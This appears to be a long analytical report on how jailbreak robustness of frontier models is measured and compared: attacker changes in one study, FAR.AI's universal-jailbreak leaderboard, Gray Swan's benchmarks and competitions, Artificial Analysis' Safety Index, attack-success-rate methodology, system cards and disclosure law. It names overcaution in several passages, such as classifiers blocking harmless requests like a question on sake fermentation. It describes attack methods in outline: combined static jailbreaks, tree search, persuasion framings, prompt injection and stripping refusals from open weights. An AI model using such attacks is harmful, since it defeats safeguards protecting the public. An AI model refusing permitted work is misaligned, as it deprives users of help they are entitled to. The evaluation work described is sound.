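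Franco adds that a stronger attacker would not make a model look safer, yet child-safety failures under tree search fell by 46%, from 76 to 41. On the same requests, successful persuasion attacks rose from one to 34, so the total barely changed, from 77 to 75. Franco's remaining argument is that the two attackers are similar in size and share an ancestry. This gives only weak reassurance, because a newer model can be much more capable than an older one of the same size.

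Anthropic's own tests are better evidence that the model changed. They did not involve Franco's attackers or judges, so the change of attacker can't explain their results. Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of plain harmful requests sent through the bare programming interface, compared with 3.06% for Fable 5. Anthropic's reviewers also found Fable 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5, Fable 5's counterpart with fewer safeguards, to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. Persuasion attacks rely on such framings.

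But the increase was smaller in Anthropic's test, and there was none on claude.ai, where both models failed on about 0.5% of requests. Anthropic saw no improvement in child safety either. In long conversations through the bare interface, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 84% of the time and Fable 5 88%, a difference within the margin of error. With safeguards on, the two models resisted Anthropic's automated cyberattack tester about equally well.

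Fable 5.1 was probably easier to persuade than Fable 5 through the API without a system prompt. The threefold difference in Franco's headline rates is much less certain, and users of the consumer site may have seen no difference. Since the June test, Anthropic has re-released Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity classifier that also flags more harmless coding requests, according to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back*.

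### Statements left over from the first version

In the revised tables, the category figures add up to the totals for each attack, and those totals reproduce the three headline rates. The text is less reliable than the tables because Franco did not update all of it when the judges changed.

The clearest case is in the conclusion, which gives "89% resisted" for Opus 4.8 under its worst attack. That was correct for the first version, where tree search succeeded on 11.51% of requests. The highest success rate against Opus 4.8 is now 8.52%, so it resisted about 91.5% of requests. The discussion of early successes also uses the old total of 477 for Fable 5 instead of 393, and gives 670 for Fable 5.1 where the table has 685.

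Other passages misstate the results by category. Franco writes that Fable 5 stays in single digits outside cybersecurity, but tree search reached 10.2% on child safety. The claim was already wrong in June, when that figure was 13.7%. According to a caption, Opus 4.8 is usually the weakest model under tree search, but Fable 5.1 was weakest in six of the ten categories.

The conclusion also says the models were tested in "hardened configurations", which is hard to reconcile with the caveat about missing production safeguards. It draws lessons about millions of daily interactions and the scale of safety investment, which the test did not measure. It also calls successful jailbreaks cheap, although Franco abandoned the PAIR campaign against Fable 5.1 because of its cost.

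## How do developers' models compare when tested alike?

Franco tested only Claude models, so we can't tell from the results whether ChatGPT or Gemini is easier to break. Developers' own figures can't be compared directly either, because each developer chooses its own tests. In 2024, Kaiyom and colleagues cited a review that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which were used on state-of-the-art models. Outside testing didn't always help, since the UK's AI Safety Institute had published results for five models without naming them.

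By late 2026, three organisations were each using one procedure to test named models from several developers. FAR.AI estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, and Gray Swan measures how often single attempts succeed. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones.

### 1,500 fixed attacks on four flagship models

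In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests are for technical details that are harmful whatever the stated purpose, and two outside experts rated each of those requests. The other half are less technical but openly malicious.

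The team assembled its attacks from 67 building blocks, which it took mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums and then adapted. A program combined the blocks at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations by hand. All 1,500 attacks were static, although some included a scripted follow-up message.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues filtered the attacks in stages. In each domain, an attack first had to get harmful answers to at least four of eight requests, then to half of 24 new ones. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain and called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them. The first stage alone took 60,000 tries per model.

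| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Plain requests answered harmfully, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attack columns count every attack that was universal in at least one domain. For the last column, the team sent each request ten times without a jailbreak and counted the request if any of the ten answers was harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro look equally safe on that measure, but the team found no universal jailbreaks for one and 249 for the other.

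The red-teamer's experience made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the hand-picked combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Random and expert attacks did best in the same domains.

Finding no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks means that they make up at most about 0.3% of the possible combinations. There are more than 100 million combinations, so up to 300,000 could still work. Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, which they consider more effective against the strongest models but too expensive to run at this scale. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave discussed how hard it is to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. According to the show notes, it takes a determined expert weeks.

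FAR.AI's pass mark for the test is the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must not reliably give harmful answers under any known or easily found combination of these techniques. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fall short. Some developers already run every defence the standard calls for, so these two models lack protection that some competitors have. Passing is much weaker evidence about a model's safeguards than failing, because the standard covers only static attacks in five domains.

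FAR.AI is a nonprofit, and Timm and colleagues name no funder for the work, but FAR.AI has interests of its own. It reports jailbreaks to the developers it ranks. Its launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also proposes making the Minimal Standard a requirement for public procurement, which would give FAR.AI considerable influence.

### What the $58 figure means

FAR.AI's headline figures are average costs of $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each average is the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The averages imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini, so most of the gap comes from how many attacks succeeded.

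The technical results don't support the announcement's claim that the $58 attack worked in every domain tested. An attack needed to be universal in only one domain to count, and none was universal against Grok 4.5 in biology. The announcement also gives a cost of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain. Another method from Timm and colleagues puts that cost at $206, by estimating what an attacker would spend before finding a first universal jailbreak and discounting near-duplicates. The dollar amounts depend on the method, but both methods rank the models in the same order.

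Timm and colleagues give a minimum cost of $14,200 in every domain for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They get this figure by assuming that the true number of universal jailbreaks in the pool could be as high as three, the usual 95% limit when a search finds none. But they give the same figure for Grok and Gemini in biology, although the published formula multiplies by each model's own price per attempt. The figure also stays the same if the attacker skips the cheap first screen and runs about 100 tries on every candidate instead of eight. It is best read as meaning that the search found no universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold spread in cost depends on this figure.

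### Why biology came out best

Neither of the two weaker models had a universal jailbreak in biology. Timm and colleagues also recorded how often each developer's interface blocked a plain harmful request before the model wrote anything. Averaged over the two kinds of request, the results were:

| Domain | Grok 4.5: cost of first jailbreak | Plain requests blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost of first jailbreak | Plain requests blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol: plain requests blocked |
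|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 39% | $307 | 1% | 1% |
| Biological | none found | 82% | none found | 99% | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 6% | $393 | 0% | 11% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% | 8% |
| Cyber | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% | 88% |

Claude Fable 5's interface blocked every request in all five domains. For Grok and Gemini, the only domain without universal jailbreaks was the one with heavy blocking, which suggests that filters account for much of the resistance to jailbreaks. Filters can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks in chemistry even though its interface blocked only 1% of the plain requests. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that developers started with biology and that safeguards take about a year to mature. Dangerous chemistry is also harder to separate from legitimate manufacturing.

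Errors by the judge may have made biology look safer than it was. On the human-labelled sample, the judge missed 20 of 60 harmful biology answers. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. Ten expert attacks still passed that threshold against the older Grok 4.3, but some attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini may have worked often and fallen short of it.

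The test also included no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have tied for first place. This matters particularly for Fable 5 because Anthropic gave Fable 5's classifiers a wider safety margin than those of earlier models, accepting that they would block more harmless requests. Gleave says that asking how sake ferments got him moved from Fable 5 to an older model.

### Gray Swan's private benchmarks and public competition

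Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers far more models. Its chemical and biological benchmarks each rank 54 models by the chance that one attempt succeeds, using both single messages and longer conversations. Many of the attacks come from Gray Swan's public competitions, and the company keeps the test items private to avoid contamination. These were the newest results at the start of December 2026:

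| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The test allows one attempt per request, which favours the defender. If every attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra had the same independent 2.9% chance of success, an attacker making ten attempts would succeed at least once about 25% of the time. For Gemini 4 Neon, the figure would be about 47%. Both figures are upper limits because some requests are probably much harder than others.

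In the Hazard Hunt competition, people attack the models directly. From 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of messages. Among the 24 models ranked, the rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

A message is a small unit, because a participant may need a long conversation to get one break. The breaks were also very unevenly distributed, with only 1,179 participants achieving any, at an average of 133 each. Someone who has found a working technique can presumably reuse it, so a model's rate depends partly on which participants attacked it and for how long.

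The 2025 competition, which Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK's AI Security Institute, had 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%. The drop to 2.8% is not good evidence that models improved, because the two contests used different models and the 2025 contest tested 44 harmful behaviours by agents, meaning models that take actions with software tools.

Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. It helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, according to Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI also sponsored $300,000 in prizes for a separate contest on hijacking agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper about an earlier competition, has co-authors from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic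 and the US and UK government institutes.

None of this shows that Gray Swan favours its clients, and two of them, OpenAI and Google, get quite different results. But clients could have an advantage even if the scoring is fair. A developer that hires Gray Swan before release can fix the weaknesses Gray Swan's red-teamers find, and the public benchmarks may then use similar attacks. Outsiders can't easily check whether this happens while the benchmark items remain private.

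### A score weighted towards refusals

The newest of the three comparisons, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026), introduced a Safety Index that combines five evaluations of 56 models. Four of the evaluations are public, including versions of FORTRESS and of OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth to check whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques.

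The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as cyberattacks, child abuse, self-harm and mass-casualty weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgment or context.

The score is a mean of two rates, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals. It therefore penalises the model that refuses everything, which FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't. The choice of weights can decide the ranking, as an invented example shows:

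| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score with equal weights | Score with three-quarters weight on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 80% | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| B | 90% | 97% | 93.5 | 91.8 |
| C, which refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50.0 | 75.0 |

Model B scores higher when the two rates are weighted equally, but Model A scores higher when refusals get more weight. Artificial Analysis says it emphasizes refusals because the harms are severe, which is reasonable for weapons. But a hospital or security firm that sends many legitimate questions on sensitive topics might prefer Model B, and would learn more from the two separate rates than from the combined score. The score also counts requests, so it doesn't show how many tries an attacker would need.

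Artificial Analysis launched the index alongside a list of risks that it drew up with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from two dozen other organisations. These partners also helped choose which harms to cover. Some, including NVIDIA, develop their own models, and others, such as Cisco and CrowdStrike, sell security products. Gray Swan and Scale AI, which created FORTRESS, are also partners, so the organisations that publish these rankings are not fully independent of one another.

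### Where the rankings agree

| Test | Hardest to break | Easiest to break |
|---|---|---|
| Static combinations, July | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (no universal jailbreaks) | Grok 4.5 (448 of 1,500 attacks) |
| Chemical benchmark, three newest models, November | GPT-6.2 Astra (1.4%) | Gemini 4 Neon (5.7%) |
| Biological benchmark, same models | GPT-6.2 Astra (2.9%) | Gemini 4 Neon (6.2%) |
| Public competition, November | GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%) |

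The Safety Index doesn't belong in this table, because its score also depends on how a model treats harmless requests. In every other test, an OpenAI model comes first or ties for first, and OpenAI does better than Google wherever both appear. These results hold for two generations of models and for both static attacks and attacks from competitions, so they probably reflect a real difference in safeguards.

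An older contest showed a similar pattern. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in 2024 open models from Chinese developers often failed within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to break, but they too usually failed within about a day.

Agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence than it may seem, because many measure much the same thing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Two tests that mainly measure strictness will tend to agree even if neither measures the other two factors well.

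### Where they disagree

FAR.AI found biology to be the best-defended domain, but all three of the newest models in Gray Swan's tracker failed more often in biology than in chemistry. The two tests use different models and requests, and they define failure differently. FAR.AI counts only attacks that succeed on at least three-quarters of the requests in a domain, while Gray Swan counts every break. A model with many scattered failures in biology, but no single technique that works reliably against it, would do well on FAR.AI's measure and badly on Gray Swan's.

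This also explains why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for either Fable 5 or Opus 4.8, while Franco's attacks succeeded on both models. A model that gave harmful answers to 10% of requests under each of the 1,500 attacks would have a break rate of 10% by Gray Swan's measure, but almost certainly no universal jailbreaks.

Cisco tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI in multi-turn conversations and found that all of them sometimes failed. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest failure rate, 7.89%, lower than that of any Claude or GPT model tested. FAR.AI and Gray Swan focus on weapons and cyberattacks, where developers have put most of their effort, whereas Cisco's tests also cover hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. A model can have strong filters for weapons but only ordinary defences against other harmful requests.

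The choice between static and adaptive attacks also matters. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a speaker for Gray Swan's competition argues that a good score against static attacks can give a false sense of security. Gray Swan has a commercial reason to say so, but Timm and colleagues accept much the same point when they call their standard minimal. An advantage of static attacks for ranking models is that every model faces the same ones.

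Test results can also go out of date. FAR.AI's published results are from July, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since. FAR.AI has promised to update its leaderboard as new models appear. Gray Swan's change log runs to 2 December, and Artificial Analysis keeps a live ranking separate from its launch results. A developer can even alter the model behind an interface without announcing it or changing the model's name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that their method can detect such changes.

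### Testing open-weight models without filters

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces, with whatever filters run there. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without safety classifiers. Its stated aim is to simulate how a motivated actor would use each model. Customers of Claude or ChatGPT can't remove the filters, but someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without them.

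The developer of an open-weight model also can't fix copies people have already downloaded. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that a jailbreak shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The developer of a hosted model could block that text for all users, but anyone with a copy of the weights can keep using it indefinitely.

The objection is that the ranking then compares a bare model with a model plus its filters. An open-weight model could refuse more reliably than a closed one and still rank lower because the closed one has a good classifier, so the score can't show which developer has the better safety training. It may also mislead a company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filters, since its users would use a different system from the one tested.

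The rule also doesn't fully simulate the threat it is meant to, because a motivated person with the weights could do more than leave out the classifier. They could remove much of the safety training by fine-tuning the model or editing out the part responsible for refusals. Testing the downloaded model as released probably understates what such a person could get from it. It probably also overstates the risk for users of a well-filtered hosted version.

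FAR.AI left open-weight models out of the first version of its leaderboard. According to The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's testers try to break each leading open-weight model that comes out and have always succeeded within hours. FAR.AI plans to add a separate section for these models once it has worked out a fair standard. Maple and colleagues tested only open-weight models, so their results can't be compared with FAR.AI's.

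Artificial Analysis' approach seems right for estimating what a determined attacker can get from each release. A company choosing a model to deploy would learn more from a test that runs each open-weight model twice, once on its own and once with the classifiers its developer recommends. Testing closed models the same way would require the developers' help, because outsiders can't switch off the filters on Claude or ChatGPT.

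## Can the figures that developers publish be compared?

OpenAI's figures give GPT-6 Astra a failure rate of 8.5% in two tests that measured different things. In a post about the model, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, so it failed to refuse 8.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the other 8.5%, which is for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Gray Swan ran that test with safeguards on and allowed up to 15 attempts per scenario.

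Claude Fable 5.1's failure rate of 5.33% on plain requests is lower than both, but this doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is safer than Astra, because nobody was attacking Fable 5.1 in that test. Readers can generally compare figures within one system card, with some care. They can rarely compare figures from two cards by the same developer, and almost never figures from different developers' cards.

### Two conditions for comparing rates

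Chouldechova and colleagues begin with an invented result in which one jailbreak succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%. These numbers are indisputable as a description of the tests, but anyone who concludes that the first jailbreak is better also assumes that the result extends to untested requests and that "better" means a higher success rate. Similarly, if 65% of patients survive for three years on a new treatment, compared with 40% on the old one, doctors still want to know how future patients would do, and they also care about side effects and cost.

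Statisticians call the number that a study produces an estimate and the unknown quantity behind it an estimand. In a jailbreak test with k tries per request, the estimand is

$$\alpha_k = \Pr_{P \sim D}\left[\, s(L(P)_t) = 1 \ \text{for some}\ t \le k \,\right].$$

D is the population of harmful requests that the tester cares about, and P is a request drawn from it. L(P)<sub>t</sub> is the model's answer on try t, and s is the true criterion for harm. The tester can't observe D or s directly, so they use a list of requests in place of D and a judge in place of s.

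Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates. Conceptual coherence means the two estimands are worth comparing. A study that compares α<sub>1</sub> for one model with α<sub>392</sub> for another fails this condition, as would a medical trial that compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. Measurement validity means each rate is a sound estimate of its own estimand, which requires a representative list and an accurate judge. A larger sample narrows the margin of error but doesn't help meet either condition.

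A definition of a harmful answer has to be relevant to safety as well as precise. If a tester defined a harmful answer as any answer containing the word "hibiscus", every judge would agree on the results, but the results would have nothing to do with safety.

Meeting both conditions is enough for a fair comparison, but readers can sometimes tell which model is more robust without meeting both. Suppose Model A gives harmful answers to 10% of requests within 100 tries, and Model B gives them to 30% on a single try, with the same requests and judge. Extra tries can't lower the share of requests that get a harmful answer, so Model A is more robust than Model B at any number of tries up to 100, even though the two figures estimate different quantities.

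### Failures in published studies

The main failure of coherence that Chouldechova and colleagues describe is in the study by Huang and colleagues, which compared 392 answers from one attack with a single answer from a rival attack. The rival attack goes through 500 versions of its jailbreak and uses only the last. For a fairer test, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest judging the answers to 392 of those versions and counting a request as broken if any of them worked.

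Their main example of poor validity is a study by Chu and colleagues, who wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate large providers' usage policies, ten in each of 16 categories. Even without a jailbreak, success rates ranged from 31% to 52% depending on the model, and reached 80% to 94% in some categories. The likely reason is that many of the requests were harmless, such as a question about how adult websites sell subscriptions.

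The political category had the same problem. Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks succeeded there more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political uses. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the category's ten requests, they found one clear violation of the policy, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly allowed. Many of the reported successes may just be models answering permitted questions.

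Judges' errors can also raise the measured success rate of one attack more than another's. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to a request, which may make the target model ramble, and common judges sometimes count rambling as success. Such an attack could get a higher measured success rate than a rival without producing any more harmful answers.

Readers often can't check for these problems. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that definitions of the attack success rate were frequently ambiguous and that the published code often left out the calculation. Even the original researchers usually can't correct a bad comparison afterwards unless they logged every attempt in detail.

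None of this applies to red teaming that only looks for examples, because a single working jailbreak is enough to prove that a defence can fail.

### From missing results to private tests

In 2024 the main problem was that developers published very little. Kaiyom and colleagues looked for 120 results (24 models on five benchmarks) and found 17, plus nine that covered only an earlier version of the model. Only three models had a current result on HarmBench, the benchmark they chose for measuring jailbreaks, and all three were OpenAI's. One of Meta's five Llama models had results, but they were all out of date. The two Qwen models and the one DeepSeek model had none.

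Google's disclosures were also patchy. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card (Google's name for a system card), although it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and risk assessments. After Google published the card, Fortune quoted the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston criticising it for leaving out details such as red-teaming results.

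Anthropic, OpenAI and Google regularly publish cards for their main models, but most of the results come from tests that nobody else can run. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 still included a score on StrongREJECT, a public test, so outsiders could at least have run something similar on a rival model. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* gives the score as 0.878 for GPT-5.2 Instant, down from 0.976 for its predecessor. The GPT-6 Astra card instead uses a private set of static jailbreaks and a separate test with adaptive attackers. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) listed only multi-turn tests under jailbreaks.

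Keeping the prompts private guards against contamination, but it also means that a reader has to rely on the developer's description of the test.

### What the cards contain

The table compares tests from the cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both from September 2026, and from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February. All three companies have since published cards for newer models. A dash means the developer's written description of the test omits the detail.

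| | Anthropic: plain requests | Anthropic: automated attacker | OpenAI: static jailbreaks | OpenAI: multi-turn jailbreaks | Google: content safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | 16 policy areas | Cyberattacks | Biology, violence, cyber | – | Policies set out in the Gemini 3 Pro card |
| Source of attacks | None | A language model without safeguards | Models told to jailbreak older GPT models | Attackers based on internal red teaming | None |
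| Attempt budget | One message | 400 calls | One try per attack | Several budgets | Not applicable |
| Judge | Deliberately strict, not named | Automatic check that the attack worked | – | Scores how much an answer could help, not named | Automated |
| Bare model or full system | Bare model, and claude.ai with its system prompt | Model with safeguards | Bare model | Bare model | Model in development |
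| Uncertainty | Margins of error | Error bars, eight runs per model | 95% intervals | – | Gives only changes in score |
| Test changed since earlier cards | Yes, "routine" updates | Yes, tasks and grader | Yes, since the GPT-5.2 card | – | See the Gemini 3 Pro card |

No two columns report the same quantity. Anthropic's automated-attacker test and OpenAI's multi-turn test are the closest match, since both use adaptive attackers. But Anthropic's attacker faces a model with its safeguards on and has to carry out a working cyberattack, while OpenAI's faces a model without added safeguards and only has to get a harmful answer.

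Google's figures are even harder to use. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card gives safety scores only as percentage increases or decreases compared with another model. An improvement of two points could mean failures fell from 3% to 1%, or from 40% to 38%. The card also states that these results come from automated tests, not red teaming, although Google (2026) describes red teaming as part of its normal process. Google Cloud's customer guide, *Safety (Responsible AI)*, warns that motivated attackers may still get past Gemini's default protections, but it doesn't quantify that risk.

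Other developers have published some results, though for models they have since replaced. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 reported rates of both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests, but did not name the rival products in its comparison. xAI's August 2025 model card for Grok 4 gave the share of harmful requests that the model answered with and without a jailbreak.

In the supplement to its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek reported unsafe answers under jailbreaks both with and without its external filter. None of the tests in the table has both results for the same jailbreaks, so readers can't tell how much of the protection in those tests comes from the model and how much from the filter.

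### Comparing models within one card

Rates in the same card are the easiest to compare, because the developer has usually run the same test on each model. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed its automated attack test by removing two tasks, adding seven and replacing one of the graders with a newer model. It then reran the test on Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The results for these four models can be compared with each other, but not with those in earlier cards.

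The plain-request test also covers several models. These are the shares of harmless answers on the bare interface:

| Model | Harmless answers | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | ± 0.73 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | ± 0.16 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | ± 0.15 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | ± 0.21 |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | ± 0.20 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, which this test leaves out, so they should score about the same. Their scores are in fact similar, which is a useful check on the margins. The gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 is much too large to be due to chance.

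The margin of error for Fable 5.1 is surprisingly wide. If these are ordinary 95% margins, it is as wide as a sample of about 3,600 independent answers would give, compared with about 53,000 for Opus 5. Anthropic reports that most of the gap between the two models' scores comes from requests about illegal drugs, so a test with fewer such requests would have shown a smaller gap, even if neither model behaved differently.

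OpenAI's static test is a less fair comparison of old and new models, because its attackers had instructions to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Suppose an older and a newer model each give harmful answers to 1,000 of the same 10,000 attacks, and an attack that works on one is no more or less likely to work on the other. If a tester keeps only the 1,000 attacks that worked on the older model, about 100 of them will also work on the newer one. The newer model would then appear to refuse 90% of attacks and the older one none, although the two are equally robust.

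The real test is less extreme, and OpenAI acknowledges that the low scores of its older models are expected. OpenAI also took half the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used to generate training data. This tests whether Astra can also resist an attacker it wasn't trained against, but it doesn't remove the bias against the older models. Attacks developed against Astra and then run on the older models would show how large the bias is.

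Astra also did better than earlier models on the multi-turn test, which is stronger evidence that it improved because the attackers respond to whichever model they face. OpenAI counts a model as successful at n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them, and it reports results for several values of n.

### Comparing one card with the next

Developers keep changing their tests, often for good reasons. In June 2026, Anthropic updated its tests on tracking and surveillance for the Sonnet 5 card to keep up with new threats. For Fable 5.1, it replaced its tests on influence operations with 16 new scenarios and ten conversations for each. The new grading counts partial help as harmful, so a model could score worse than its predecessor did on the old tests even if both behave the same way.

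Anthropic notes that its results for older models differ from those in earlier system cards because it has updated the tests. OpenAI advises against comparing scores across cards, since its policies, graders and datasets change over time. It adds that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released.

Cards can also change after publication. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores 19 days after release because of a misconfigured test. None of those scores was an attack success rate, but anyone quoting a figure from a card should give the date of the version they used.

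Even the phrase "bare model" can be ambiguous. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI systems for biological risks, examined several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. The versions shared one underlying checkpoint but had different safeguards, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). An early version with the biology classifiers off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request, as did every version with full production safeguards.

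OpenAI found that jailbreak resistance fell in GPT-6.2. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the company as saying that it then adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. A reader comparing GPT-6 with GPT-6.2 would need to know whether each figure dates from before or after that adjustment.

The rate may also depend on the user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can apply a stricter boundary to accounts the company has flagged as potentially high risk. If OpenAI flags a red-teamer's account halfway through a test, the model could be stricter in the second half, and the final rate would not describe either setting.

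### What the law requires

Anthropic treats its frontier models as subject to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). Both cover testing for severe risks, but neither specifies an attack success rate that developers must publish.

The EU code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. If a model's safety depends on its safeguards, the developer must also test whether people can get around them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

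The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories have to publish a summary of each report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove details that would weaken security or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Act separately requires a public summary of training data, such as OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but this doesn't help with test results.

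Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers of frontier models to publish a report when they release a new one. The report must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

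The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Most categories in an ordinary jailbreak benchmark, such as harassment and small-scale fraud, therefore fall outside these reports. A developer could probably comply with both sets of rules without publishing any figure that readers could compare with another developer's.

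### What outside assessors can publish

Developers have used outside testers for years, but readers often see only the developer's account of the results. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the firm 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and found nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. It also reports the 11 candidate breaks from Trajectory Labs and explains why it discounts them. Its reasons may be right, but Anthropic is making the final judgment on a test of its own model.

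Developers and outsiders can also disagree about what counts as a success. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, the two sides had different success criteria (s), so they could have agreed on every fact and still reported different rates.

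In autumn 2026 both companies gave outsiders more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can't block their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

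OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

These terms are an improvement on having only the developer's summary, but they don't guarantee comparable attack success rates, because an assessor may be working on something else. For example, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR published an estimate in November that AI had sped up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. That estimate is useful, but it is unrelated to jailbreaks.

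Delays in publishing results also matter because models change quickly. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered its final report to OpenAI on 13 November and published its summary on 2 December. OpenAI had time to act on the findings before it released the model, but customers could not read the summary until 15 days after the release.

### Why developers hold back detail

The strongest reason for secrecy is security. People could copy a working jailbreak from a system card, and a detailed account of how a classifier works could help them get past it. Developers also want to keep test prompts out of training data and protect commercial secrets. Anthropic released its *Risk Report* (2026) only in redacted form, with a section on the scope of the redactions.

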